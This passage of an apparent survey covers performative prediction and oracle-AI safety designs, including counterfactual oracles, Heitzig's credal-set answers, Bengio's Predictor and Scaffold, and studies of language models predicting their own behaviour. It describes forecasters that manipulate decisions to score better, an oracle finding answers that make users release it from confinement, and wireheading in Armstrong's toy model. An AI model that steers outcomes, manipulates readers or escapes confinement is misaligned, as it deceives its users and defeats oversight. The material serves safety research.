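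Even this remedy fails when there are three or more outcomes, as in a choice among three suppliers. For any proper rule the developer chooses, some reaction function within the allowed strength of influence makes every optimal report wrong by more than a certain amount. When influence is weak, that amount is at least proportional to the strength of the influence.

Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasters that minimise the Brier loss to estimate how large typical errors might be. With two outcomes and linear reactions, the largest errors reached the theoretical limit for slopes up to 0.5. They then generated 1,000 random linear reactions with five outcomes and found the optimal report for 948 of them, abandoning the others after two minutes of computing. The distance between the reported and true probabilities (the square root of the summed squared differences) averaged 0.10, and the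 distance between the report and the fixed point averaged 0.15. Stronger influence tended to produce larger errors, but the position of the fixed point mattered more. An actual assistant's reaction may be very different from a random one, so these results mainly show that large errors aren't limited to unusual examples.

### Which training methods reward influence

A developer using the same score can end up with a forecast of either 0.6 or 1, depending on how the training method treats the outcome. In repeated retraining, the developer publishes a forecast, observes the outcomes, finds the forecast that would have scored best on them, and publishes that one next. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, each new forecast is f applied to the previous one. This is the same as the revision procedure, which converges to 0.6 for this assistant.

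Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, changes the forecast in small steps in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose the developer draws an outcome y after each forecast and adjusts p to reduce (p − y)², treating y as a fixed number. The average adjustment then depends only on 2(p − f(p)), the error term from the formula above, and the influence term drops out. Programmers can also remove the influence term deliberately with a "stop-gradient", an instruction to treat a quantity as constant when computing the adjustment. In both cases the average adjustment is zero at a fixed point, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that training that starts near a fixed point converges to it if the forecast's influence there is weak enough.

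Other methods reward the forecaster for its effect on the outcome:

- Policy-gradient methods try various forecasts and make the ones that scored well more probable. Since a forecast of 1 loses 0.20 on average and 0.6 loses 0.24, they favour 1.
- Q-learning estimates the average score of each possible forecast and then picks the highest, with the same result.
- A search over training settings can favour influence even if every candidate model was trained with a stop-gradient. If the developer keeps the settings with the lowest total loss, models that happened to make their outcomes predictable have an advantage.

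*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) adds that a model may itself search for the forecast with the best expected score, either by design or because it learned to. A model trained only on historical data, which it could not influence, might also generalise its aim of scoring well to situations where it knows it has influence. Blocking the gradient therefore removes one incentive during training but does not guarantee what the trained model will try to do.

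### Finding a stable prediction

A developer who prefers stable predictions must still find one. This is easy for a single probability and a continuous reaction f. If f(0.5) is above 0.5, there must be a fixed point between 0.5 and 1, and the developer can search for it by repeatedly testing the midpoint and halving the range.

When there are many numbers to predict, the difficulty of finding a stable prediction depends sharply on how strongly predictions influence outcomes. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) measure this influence by a quantity that, for squared error, is the largest factor by which the reaction can stretch the distance between two predictions. When it is below 1, repeated retraining converges quickly. When it is slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable prediction is as hard as finding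 a Nash equilibrium in a general game, which they consider unlikely to have an efficient solution. The problem is this hard even with squared error and straight-line reactions.

The hardness result concerns a single prediction that is stable by itself. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid it by running a learning algorithm for T rounds, saving the model from each round, and publishing predictions from a saved model picked at random. The algorithm must have "no regret", meaning that its average loss eventually comes close to that of the best single model in hindsight, judged on the outcomes that actually occurred. They prove that the random mixture is then stable up to an error of about the total regret divided by T, so no fixed model would do noticeably better on the data the mixture produces. They assume nothing about how people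 or programs react, so the result holds even when a small change in the prediction causes an abrupt change in the reaction.

This guarantee is much weaker than a correct forecast, as the contrary assistant shows. If the developer retrains on all past outcomes, the forecasts are the running averages described earlier, which approach 1/2. This method has no regret. About half of the outcomes are A, and a constant forecast of 1/2 would do no better on them. A random mixture of the method's forecasts is therefore approximately stable, even though every forecast in it is wrong.

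Stability can also coincide with the worst possible score. Perdomo gives an example in which the probability of the event is p + 0.01 for forecasts p up to 1/2 and p − 0.01 for higher ones, so no single forecast is correct. A forecaster that randomly announces either 1/2 or a slightly higher number can satisfy every continuous test of calibration to within any chosen tolerance, but its expected loss is about 0.25, the highest for any forecast. Announcing 0 or 1 would give an expected loss of 0.01.

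He concludes that a good predictor should sometimes steer events as well as match them. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) had also argued in *Outside the Echo Chamber* for minimising the loss with the model's influence included, since stable models can be far from optimal. Oesterheld and colleagues treat the incentive to steer as a danger. The disagreement is partly about what the loss measures. A hospital whose loss included patients' deaths would want a predictor whose influence lowered that loss. The Brier loss on the supplier forecast measures only how predictable the recommendation is and how well the forecast matches it. An assistant could get a nearly perfect score by always following its own forecast, even if it forecast the worse supplier.

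### Scoring two forecasters against each other

The company could compare two forecasters instead of changing how it trains one. Hudson studies a decision maker who asks what would happen under each action and then chooses based on the answers. A single forecaster can then improve its expected score by steering the choice. Suppose that supplier A would deliver on time with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.25, and that the company will choose whichever has the higher forecast. Under the logarithmic score, an honest forecaster's expected score is −0.69, because the company chooses A, whose delivery is as unpredictable as a coin toss. If the forecaster instead gives A a probability of only 0.2 and reports B honestly, the company chooses B. The forecaster's expected score rises to −0.56, but the company gets the worse supplier.

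Othman and Sandholm, who devised the example's numbers in 2010, proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike solves this problem for a single forecaster when the decision maker always takes the action that looks best. Hudson's solution is to use two forecasters and give each its own score minus the other's. Neither gains an advantage by making the outcome more predictable, because that helps both equally. If one forecaster gives A a probability of 0.2, the other can report the true 0.5. A company that goes by the more favourable forecast for each supplier will choose A, and the honest forecaster will gain 0.22 on average while the other loses the same amount.

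Hudson proves that, in every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the best action and both forecasters report honestly on it. The theorem also covers larger groups, where each forecaster receives its own score minus the average of the others' scores. Only rules whose scores sum to a constant, as these do, can give this guarantee while treating outcomes and forecasters symmetrically.

The same subtraction removes the incentive to exaggerate in the original supplier question. Suppose two forecasters predict the assistant's recommendation, and the assistant sees the average of their forecasts. If one reports 0.6 and the other reports 1, the average is 0.8 and the probability of A becomes 0.7. Their expected squared errors, excluding the uncertainty they share, are 0.01 and 0.09, so the forecaster who reported 1 loses by 0.08. A forecaster whose rival reports 0.6 does best by also reporting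 0.6.

In Hudson's experiments, a small neural network predicted eight possible outcomes for each of eight actions, and a simulated decision maker acted on its predictions. Hudson deliberately let the training signal include the network's influence on the choice. Ordinary training made the network more accurate about the actions it steered the decision maker towards, but less accurate overall, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Competitive training improved both accuracy and results. It also removed manipulation that a network had already learned. When the two competing predictions differed slightly, it did this faster than training that only blocked the network's influence from the training signal.

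The main theorem assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, although the experiment with slightly different predictions suggests that small disagreements do little harm. Forecasters also have only a weak incentive to be honest about actions that nobody takes, because no outcome tests those forecasts. A decision maker who wants reliable answers about several actions has to take each of them with some probability.

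### Alice's promotion and the accuracy of beliefs

Philosophers reached the same formula by asking which credences are most accurate. In 2013, Hilary Greaves described several cases in which the facts depend on what someone believes. Campbell-Moore adapted one of them into the case of Alice, whose boss promotes her exactly when her credence in promotion is below 1/2. If we score only this credence and measure inaccuracy by squared error, her best credence is 1/2, as it is for the contrary assistant.

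Michael Caie argued in 2013 that an agent like Alice should care only about how accurate her credences would be in the situation that results from having them. This is performative optimality applied to beliefs instead of reports. It has a surprising consequence once we also count the accuracy of her credence that she won't be promoted.

| Credence in promotion | Credence in no promotion | What happens | Total squared error |
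|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | promoted | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | not promoted | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | not promoted | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | not promoted | 0.25 |

The last row has the lowest error of any pair of credences, but its two numbers add up to 1.5. Credence 1/2 in promotion is just high enough to prevent the promotion, so Alice's credence of 1 that she won't be promoted is exactly right. If being rational means having the most accurate credences in this sense, Alice has to break the laws of probability to be rational.

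In a later paper, *A Problem for Credal Consequentialism*, Caie discusses the view that rational credences are those an agent expects to be epistemically best. The view also permits "epistemic bribes", in which someone adopts an unreasonable belief about one thing to make their other beliefs more accurate. Caie doesn't think such results clearly refute the view, since a simple theory that is right about most ordinary cases might reveal something surprising about the unusual ones. Caie objects instead that in many further cases the view can't distinguish rational credences from irrational ones at all.

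Campbell-Moore shows that Caie's 2013 standard can also require negative credences, or different credences in logically equivalent sentences. What it requires can even change with the choice of inaccuracy measure. She suggests that an agent should instead judge possible credences by how accurate they look from its current ones. If Alice's current credence in promotion is c, she expects a credence of x to have a squared error of

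c(1 − x)² + (1 − c)x²,

which is smallest when x = c. In the same way, if her current credence in not being promoted is 1 − c, that is also the value she expects to be most accurate. She therefore has no reason to adopt credences that break the laws of probability. Like a stop-gradient, this standard holds the probabilities of the outcomes fixed while the credence varies.

Oesterheld and colleagues connect the two standards to theories of choice. Evidential decision theory, applied to beliefs, leads to performative optimality because it treats adopting a credence as evidence about the outcome. Greaves discusses a causal theory in which the agent keeps deliberating until its credences are in balance, and this theory leads to fixed points.

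Alice's case has no fixed point, so if she knows both her own credence and her boss's rule, judging accuracy from her current credences doesn't tell her where to settle. Her credence keeps switching between 0 and 1. Campbell-Moore connects this way of judging accuracy to the revision theory, where the same kind of switching occurs.

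## Oracle designs for questions whose answer changes the outcome

An oracle AI is an AI system that only answers questions. It is unrelated to reflective oracles. Some safety researchers favour such systems because a machine that takes no other actions has fewer ways to do harm. But an oracle can still change the world through its answers, and when each of several answers would come true if the oracle gave it, a rule of honesty doesn't determine which one to give.

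Heitzig illustrates this with a founder who asks an oracle AI how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, which will affect how much they invest and how hard everyone works. If the oracle announces 0.1, the probability of success becomes 0.1. Announcements of 0.8 and 0.9 also come true, although 0.8 is an unstable fixed point, like the middle one in the bank-run example. The Brier loss is 0.09 for both 0.1 and 0.9, so it doesn't favor either. Yet the startup is nine times as likely to succeed if the oracle announces 0.9, so whatever picks the number is making a decision about the founder's future. Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to use this freedom for its own aims, such as making the world easier to predict.

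### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a design called the counterfactual oracle. They assumed the worst about the system: that it is arbitrarily intelligent, and that at least one possible answer would lead its users to release it from confinement. Their design removes the reward for finding that answer. Applied to the supplier question, it has four steps:

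1. The oracle AI puts its forecast p in a protected store, where neither the manager nor the assistant can read it.
2. A random device decides whether to erase the forecast. The chance of erasure is small, and the oracle AI can't tell in advance when it will happen.
3. After an erasure, nobody ever reads p. An automatic system waits for the recommendation, scores p against it with a proper scoring rule, and rewards the oracle AI accordingly.
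4. Without an erasure, the oracle AI gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do the manager and the assistant see p.

The oracle AI can therefore earn a reward only when p has no readers and so no influence. Suppose the assistant recommends A with probability 0.3 when it finds no forecast in its file. The expected Brier loss after an erasure is then (p − 0.3)² + 0.21, which is lowest at p = 0.3. The 0.21 is the loss from uncertainty, and the oracle AI can no longer reduce it by exaggerating its forecast. It would also earn nothing by writing a message that persuaded its readers to do something.

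It matters that the random device acts after the oracle AI has answered. In the Arbital article *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Paul Christiano argues for choosing training cases at random in this way. A system that can't tell which of its answers will become training cases can't behave well only in those cases.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the forecast, company number i earned 26 − i. If people read it, the company earned 70 per cent of that amount plus 60 per cent of the forecast. They trained the network only on forecasts that were erased before anyone read them, and its error on those fell to zero. For a company that would have earned 6, it forecast 6, but the company earned 7.8 once people had read the forecast. The correct public forecast was 10.5, because 70 per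 cent of 6 is 4.2, and 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

### Four designs in one toy model

In 2019 Armstrong compared this design with three others in a simpler setting. In each round an oracle AI announces a number x between −5 and 5, and a random outcome y follows, with a mean and variance that depend on x. The loss is (x − y)², which on average equals the squared distance from x to the mean outcome, plus the variance.

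The model has two ordinary fixed points. At x = −2 the standard deviation is 1, so the average loss is 1. At x = 4 the standard deviation is 4, so the average loss is 16. At x = −2.5 the outcome is always −3, so the loss is only 0.25 even though the announcement is wrong. Armstrong also added a tiny region around 2.5 where making the announcement hacks the set-up or tricks its users, and the loss is zero. Researchers call this kind of cheating wireheading.

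| Design | Announcement it settles on | Average loss when people read it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own influence | 4 or −5 | 16 or 9 |
| Picks the best of 11 whole numbers | −2 or −3 | 1 |
| Picks the best of 101 numbers | 2.5 | 0 |
| Learns only from erased rounds | 1 | 2 |

The first design starts at a random number and then always announces the average of the outcomes so far. In 69.3 per cent of 1,000 runs it converged to 4, and in the rest it got stuck at the lower limit of −5. This is a form of repeated retraining, so it moves towards the fixed point that attracts revisions, regardless of the loss there. Its loss was lower while it was learning than after it had converged. An oracle AI that doesn't model its own influence has no incentive to manipulate anyone, but its influence can still do harm.

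The second design is the "low-bandwidth oracle", which Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed alongside the counterfactual one. It may choose only from a short list of answers that its designers think are safe. In the toy model, it tries each whole number many times and keeps the one with the lowest loss. −2 and −3 tie, and each wins in about half the runs. The third design uses the same method but tries numbers in steps of 0.1. Its longer list includes 2.5, so it finds the hack and announces it from then on.

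Limiting an oracle AI to a short list of answers makes a hack less likely, but its answer can still affect which outcome happens. If the assistant uses the oracle's forecast to break ties between two suppliers, an oracle that may answer only "A" or "B" still determines which one the assistant recommends. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that the worst questions for this design are those where the oracle can make an unlikely possibility likely by naming it.

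In the last design, the device erases the announcement in one round in ten and puts 0 in its place. The average outcome after 0 is 1, so the oracle AI learns to announce 1. Announcing 2.5 wouldn't help it, because the hack doesn't work when nobody receives the announcement. When people read the 1, however, the average outcome is 2, and with a standard deviation of 1 the loss is 2. Armstrong drew the curves to bring out each kind of behaviour, so the numbers illustrate the incentives but don't show how often real systems would find a hack.

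### What the erased cases leave out

A counterfactual oracle answers a different question from the one the manager asked, because it assumes that nobody reads its answer. It reports a 0.3 probability of A, but the probability is 0.45 once the assistant reads this. The result is worse for the contrary assistant, which recommends A when it has no forecast. The oracle reports 1, and the assistant then recommends B. Heitzig objects that the premise "assuming I never learn this answer" is false for anybody who has just learned it.

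Sometimes people want to know what would happen if no one read the prediction. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) gives the example of asking about future risks, where the best prediction is one that its readers then prevent from coming true. Similarly, a manager who wants the assistant's opinion of A, uninfluenced by the assistant's own forecast, should prefer 0.3 to 0.6.

Scoring only erased forecasts also slows learning. If the device erases one forecast in 100 and the manager asks one question a day, the oracle AI gets fewer than four scored examples a year. Participants in an online discussion, *problems with counterfactual oracles*, pointed out that such a system would give almost random answers for a long time, and people would read nearly all of them. They also thought that a reward of zero for every unerased answer could train it incorrectly. Leaving unerased answers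 out of training avoids the second problem, and training beforehand on old records reduces the first.

Someone also has to ensure that the erased cases yield the right information. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that the question "Will this treatment work?" is useful only if doctors test the treatment even when they haven't seen the answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the system's planning model. Nobody then has to go without an answer, but its accuracy depends on how well that model represents a world in which nobody reads the answer.

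Another difficulty is that fixed points can return when there is more than one forecaster. Suppose two counterfactual oracles answer the supplier question, each with its own random device. When the first forecast is erased, the assistant usually still reads the second one, p₂. The first oracle therefore does best to report 0.3 + 0.5p₂, and the second does best to report 0.3 + 0.5p₁. If double erasures are rare enough to ignore, both conditions hold only at the original fixed point, p₁ = p₂ = 0.6. In the startup example, all three fixed points would return. Rubi and Johannes, who studied oracle AIs in the SERI MATS mentorship programme, imagine this happening between two companies whose systems both predict semiconductor prices. A single device that erased both forecasts together would prevent it, but competitors would have to agree to share one. Repeating a question after an erasure causes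 the same problem, which is why Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting it to a second oracle AI.

Finally, training may not determine what the system has learned to predict. Rubi and Johannes consider a model trained on historical records that its own predictions had not influenced. A model that predicts what will actually happen fits those records just as well as one that predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. Their predictions differ only after people start reading the answers. Erasures give better evidence, because the model has to answer without knowing whether anybody will read it. But as *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* acknowledges, training might still produce a model that doesn't try to minimise its loss on the current question given an erasure. For example, a model that tried to reduce its loss on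 later questions would have a reason to influence people through the answers they do read.

### An answer that is a set

Heitzig accepts that an oracle AI's answer influences the outcome, and tries to remove the oracle's choice of answer by having a fixed rule determine it. The oracle reports a credal set C, which is a set of probabilities that it treats as admissible. Let f(C) be the probability of the event after the oracle announces C. The empty set ∅ stands for a refusal to answer, so f(∅) is the no-information baseline.

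Requiring only that f(C) belong to C would still leave the oracle AI with a choice. In the startup example, {0.1} and {0.9} both meet this condition. They have no member in common, so there is no smallest set that meets it. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 also meets it, but is useless.

Heitzig's condition is stricter. Somebody who hears C may narrow it down to any subset C′ and act as if that had been the answer. He requires C to be exactly the set of probabilities that such readings can produce:

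C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

No way of reading the answer can then make it false, and each value in it would result from some reading. If F(C) denotes the right-hand side, enlarging C can only add members to F(C), because a larger set has all the subsets of a smaller one. F is therefore monotone, so the Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees a smallest set with F(C) = C, which the oracle AI reports.

The empty set is a subset of every set, so every solution contains the baseline and the answer is never empty. If the announcement has no effect on the event, the answer is a single number. The answer is the whole range from 0 to 1 only if no narrower set satisfies the equation.

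The oracle AI would also have nothing to choose if it reported every probability that any announcement could cause. For the assistant with the reaction 0.3 + 0.5p, those probabilities range from 0.3 to 0.8. But announcing this range narrows the probabilities that can result. Once the oracle AI has ruled out forecasts above 0.8, no reading of its answer can raise the probability above 0.7.

The smallest solution can be built by applying F repeatedly, starting from the empty set. Suppose the assistant reacts to the upper end of the set it reads, and recommends A with probability 0.3 if the set is empty. The first step gives {0.3}, and each later step adds the next revised forecast: 0.45, then 0.525, and so on towards 0.6. If the oracle AI announced the whole infinite list, the assistant would react to its upper end and the probability would be 0.6, which no finite step adds to the list. Heitzig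 therefore allows only closed sets, which contain the limits of their members. If similar sets always produce similar reactions, adding the limits to the results of the finite steps gives the smallest closed solution.

### From the baseline to the equilibrium

Giving a manager an infinite list of numbers is awkward, so Heitzig also considers requiring the answer to be an interval. He proves a simple result that holds if the reaction to a single number is continuous and never falls as the number rises, and if announcing an interval never leads to a probability outside the range of reactions to the individual numbers in it.

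The smallest interval then runs from the baseline a to the fixed point that revision reaches from a. Under these conditions, F turns the interval from l to u into the interval from the smaller of a and f(l) to the larger of a and f(u), so each end moves independently of the other. If f(a) is above a, the lower end stays at a while the upper end moves through a, f(a), f(f(a)) and so on. This sequence never falls, so it converges, and by continuity its limit is a fixed point. Any interval that solves the equation must contain a, so it must also contain f(a) and every later term, and therefore everything from a up to the limit. If f(a) is below a, the same argument applies in the downward direction.

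For the first assistant, with a baseline of 0.3, the intervals are 0.3 to 0.45, then 0.3 to 0.525, and in the limit 0.3 to 0.6. This assumes the assistant responds to an interval as it would to some number inside it. If it uses the midpoint, for example, announcing "between 0.3 and 0.6" has the same effect as forecasting 0.45, and the probability of A becomes 0.525.

This interval is less informative than 0.6, which would also have been correct. The assistant has only one fixed point, so there was no choice between fixed points to remove, and the interval includes 0.3 only because a refusal counts as one of the readings. Kripke's method, which starts from the full range and removes what is impossible, gave 0.6 for the same assistant. Heitzig's method starts from nothing and adds what could happen.

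If the contrary assistant recommends A when it has no forecast, the answer is the set {0, 1}. The baseline is 1, announcing 1 leads to 0, and announcing anything else leads to 0 or 1. Campbell-Moore found the same set for Alice's promotion. If the answer has to be an interval, it becomes "between 0 and 1", which is uninformative.

The oracle AI can ensure that the computation stops by rounding each interval outwards to a fixed precision. With two decimal places, the upper end for the first assistant goes through 0.30, 0.45, 0.53, 0.57 and 0.59, then stops at 0.60. Rounding is harder with three suppliers, where an answer is a region in two dimensions. Two shapes with corners on a grid can overlap in a shape whose corners are off the grid, so there may be no smallest permitted shape to round to. Heitzig instead fixes in advance which directions the sides may face and which positions they may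 take. If an answer consists of d numbers and k measures the fineness of the scheme, rounding moves a convex answer by at most 3d/k. With d = 2 and k = 600, the error is at most 0.01.

The rounded answer always contains the exact convex one, so it is never more precise than the theory justifies. There are finitely many permitted shapes, so the steps must end. But each step has to consider the reaction to every sub-answer, which can take a lot of computation unless something like the interval theorem's second condition holds.

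### What the founder hears

For the startup, Heitzig sets the baseline at 0.4 and assumes that ambiguity unsettles people. If the announced set has midpoint m and width w, the probability of success is

f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) · f(m) + 0.6w · 0.4,

where f(m) is the reaction to the single number m. The wider the answer, the closer the outcome stays to 0.4.

On a fine grid, the smallest solution contains everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus separate points such as 0.27, 0.31 and 0.40. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9, although either would come true if announced. Revision starts from the baseline of 0.4, which is below the threshold at 0.8, so it moves down to 0.1 and never reaches the better outcomes. The separate points appear because the founder's dislike of ambiguity violates the second condition of the interval theorem. If that condition held, the smallest solution would be the interval from 0.1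 to 0.4, which also omits 0.8 and 0.9.

Heitzig defends omitting the other fixed points in the interval case, since a reader who really starts at the baseline won't reach them. He also rejects going to the nearest stable fixed point. From a baseline of 0.6, for instance, the nearest one is 0.9, but revision leads to 0.1.

The founder might well complain that the oracle AI had withheld the good news. Heitzig offers a variant that treats all the possible futures alike. It gives the smallest solution that contains the baseline and every single-number forecast that would come true if announced. For the founder, this is the interval from 0.10 to 0.90, which gives her very little information. After hearing it, she has a chance of about 0.41. Heitzig leaves open which of the two rules is better.

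Both rules leave the system no discretion over a particular question, but whoever picks the rule still has discretion, and so does whoever decides what happens after a refusal. If a refusal left the startup with a probability of 0.85, the interval theorem would give an answer of 0.85 to 0.9, even with the same company and investors. A developer could therefore steer the founder by changing what happens after a refusal.

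### A Predictor and a Scaffold

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, divide the work between two programs. The Predictor is a trained model that estimates probabilities from a fixed body of data. The Scaffold is code that queries the Predictor and selects what to release. The design is part of Scientist AI, a programme that aims to build systems that explain and predict without having goals.

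The Predictor treats the released forecast as set from outside and answers the question "If the released forecast were q, how likely would A be?" For the first assistant, its answer is 0.3 + 0.5q. Each q has one correct answer, so the Predictor never has to choose between fixed points. The Scaffold then looks for a q for which the Predictor's answer is also q, and finds 0.6.

For the startup, the Scaffold finds that q is consistent at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, so the design needs a rule for choosing one. Bengio and colleagues require this rule to be explicit and auditable. It might select the candidate with the lowest predicted probability of a harm the designers have specified. If no q is consistent, the Scaffold can release the one with the smallest gap between q and the Predictor's answer. For the contrary assistant, that is 0.5, with a gap of 0.5, so a manager who saw the forecast without the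 gap would be badly misled.

Before releasing an answer, the Scaffold also uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the probability of the specified harm compared with withholding it. If the increase reaches a threshold, the Scaffold withholds the answer. The system therefore accounts for the effects of its answers, but it does so in code that people can read, and nothing in the Predictor's training rewards it for those effects. Developers may add later outcomes to the data for a new training run, but they may not use what happened after deployment to choose between versions of the Predictor.

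Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the risk that training produces a dangerous Predictor anyway. They group all possible Predictors by training loss. The risk is at most the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase the share in any group. They argue that both numbers are small, because a serious harm would require many coordinated errors and training gives no signal that points towards them. But nobody can compute either number directly. A search could refute the claim by finding many dangerous Predictors, but it couldn't prove it.

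Heitzig offers his smallest set as a selection rule for the Scaffold because it leaves nothing to judgement. The fit is imperfect, since the Scaffold releases one forecast and his rule yields a set. The two proposals would also treat the founder very differently. If the designers had listed the failure of her company as a harm, a Scaffold that minimised predicted harm would give her a forecast of 0.9. The people who wrote the rule would then be openly choosing between futures. That seems reasonable when everyone affected agrees on what counts as harm, but her competitors might not count her company's failure as one.

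### How much each design must know about the reaction

The designs need very different amounts of information about f, as the table shows for the assistant with the reaction 0.3 + 0.5p and a baseline of 0.3.

| Design | What it needs to know | Its report |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | What happens when nobody reads the forecast | 0.3 |
| Predictor and Scaffold | The reaction to any single number | 0.6 |
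| Heitzig's smallest interval | The baseline, and the reactions to numbers and intervals | 0.3 to 0.6 |

The counterfactual oracle needs the least, but its readers must work out for themselves how its answer changes the outcome. A manager who wants to know what will happen after the assistant reads 0.3 needs to know f to calculate the 0.45.

The other two designs depend on how the assistant would react to announcements that nobody has made. Each question produces one outcome, after one announcement, and gives no direct evidence about reactions to the others. With two decimal places, there are 101 possible numbers to announce and 5,151 possible intervals. Heitzig lists estimating f as an open problem. His interval theorem reduces the work to estimating the baseline and a single path of revisions, but only if the assistant's reactions to intervals satisfy the second condition, which has to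 be checked. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating toy situations in which a prediction changes the outcome and adding the results to the training data. They also assume that causes will work the same way in future cases as in past ones.

Mistakes about f don't affect the three reports equally. In the earlier case where the true reaction is 0.3 + 0.25p, a Scaffold that relies on the old estimate announces 0.6 instead of 0.4. The counterfactual oracle still reports 0.3 because it never used the slope. The interval from 0.3 to 0.6 also remains correct, since an assistant that reacts to its midpoint recommends A with probability 0.41. But a large enough underestimate of the slope would make the interval wrong. If the true slope were 0.7, the probability would be 0.615, just outside the interval.

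## How well language models predict their own behaviour

Each oracle design in the previous section relies on an estimate of how the assistant will behave, and the simplest way to get one is to ask the assistant. Several research groups have tested how accurate such answers are. Nearly all of them studied the easy case, in which the model never sees its forecast again and nobody acts on it.

### The standard test

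For the supplier question, the test would run as follows:

1. In one conversation, show the assistant two quotes and ask which supplier it would recommend if somebody gave it the task.
2. In a separate conversation, with no record of the first, give it the same quotes and the task itself.
3. Repeat this with many pairs of quotes and count how often the forecast matches the recommendation.

The two conversations share no context, so the reaction function is constant, meaning the forecast doesn't change the probability of the output it predicts. Each pair of quotes therefore has one correct probability, and any difference between the forecast and that probability is the forecaster's error.

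Even a perfect forecaster may score well below 100 per cent, because models choose their words partly at random. Suppose the assistant sees the same two quotes repeatedly and recommends quote A in 70 per cent of conversations. The best single guess is A, which will be wrong 30 per cent of the time. Researchers can avoid this by setting the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable next token. They can also ask for a probability instead of a single guess and compare it with the frequency over many runs.

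Self-prediction scores need to be compared with a baseline. If a model continues 80 per cent of number sequences with an even number, a forecaster that always predicts "even" will score 80 per cent without looking at the sequences. Researchers also usually ask about a property of the answer, such as its second letter, because a model asked for its whole answer could succeed by ignoring the words "what would you say if" and simply answering.

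### Training a model to predict itself

Much of the later work responds to an experiment in *Looking Inward* by Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025). They recorded how several models answered prompts from twelve datasets, then asked each model about properties of its answers, such as whether a number would be even or whether a business decision would favour wealth. The models had to reply without step-by-step reasoning. At first they did about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 correct self-predictions from six of the datasets and tested it on the other six.

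| Model whose answers are predicted | Its own accuracy before training | Its own accuracy after training | Accuracy of the other model after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.6% | 49.4% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 26.4% | 48.5% | 31.8% |

The last column shows a test of privileged access. Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o on the same number and mix of examples of Llama's behaviour as Llama had received, and did the same with the roles reversed. If Llama's self-predictions relied only on those examples, GPT-4o, the more capable model, should have predicted Llama at least as well as Llama did. It did much worse, and its accuracy levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples. The advantage was small for the older GPT-3.5, which predicted itself only 0.8 percentage points better than other models predicted it.

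The trained models also gave better probabilities. Suppose a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent. A perfectly calibrated forecast of the second letter would give "a" a probability of 0.7. On one dataset, Llama's average deviation from its true frequencies fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after it trained on its own behaviour, while training the other model on Llama's behaviour reduced the deviation only to 21.3. The training examples contained only each model's most likely answer, so they gave no direct information about these frequencies.

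In a further experiment, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned the GPT-4o they had trained to predict its own behaviour on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of these examples asked the model what it would do. On new prompts where its answers had changed, its forecasts matched the new answer 35.4 per cent of the time and the old one 21.7 per cent, so they had at least partly adjusted to the change.

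The models failed when the answer was long. They could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, and even the trained GPT-4o did no better than the baseline at predicting the third word of its answer. The 2024 version of *Looking Inward* offers a likely reason. A model that replies immediately has only a single pass through the network to make its prediction, and many properties of a story depend on hundreds of tokens that it would have to work out within that pass. Most models also failed to predict whether their answers would be correct. The training also did not consistently improve other kinds of self-knowledge, such as the ability to coordinate with a copy of the same model.

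### Forecasts without special training

A manager who asks an assistant to predict its own behaviour will probably be using a model that nobody has trained to do so. *Me, Myself, and π* tested ten such models on 796 questions of four kinds. In the first two, described earlier, the model names a particular word of its coming answer or predicts the choice it would make after reasoning about an ethical dilemma. In the third, the model sees one of its own answers and picks which of five wordings of a question produced it. In the fourth, the model writes ten clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model tries to guess the word from them.

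The models named the right word between 38 and 60 per cent of the time. They picked the right wording 36 to 61 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Every model scored above 90 per cent on the clues, so that task shows little difference between them. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, by a margin that chance would produce about 2 per cent of the time.

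On the dilemmas, GPT-5.2's forecast of what it would choose after reasoning was much closer to its eventual choices than the answer it gave when it had to choose immediately. The paper concludes that the model has hidden access to its own long-term behaviour. Another possible explanation is that asking for a forecast makes a model consider the dilemma more broadly, as reasoning would. The paper also found that the forecasting question spread the attention of another model, Qwen3-32B, over more of the text, which fits this explanation.

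Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, found much weaker abilities in 15 models. They put the score for guessing at 50 per cent in each of their three tests:

- **Associations.** A model lists five words it associates with a target word, and in another session predicts which of several words were on its list. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 63 per cent.
- **Refusals.** A model predicts whether it will answer each of about 1,000 questions, some harmless and some about crime or other dangers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 32 per cent.
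- **Difficulty.** A model sorts four exam questions by how hard it will find them. A question it gets wrong counts as harder than one it gets right, and a longer answer counts as harder than a shorter one. Larger models put about 70 per cent of pairs in the right order and smaller ones about 60 per cent.

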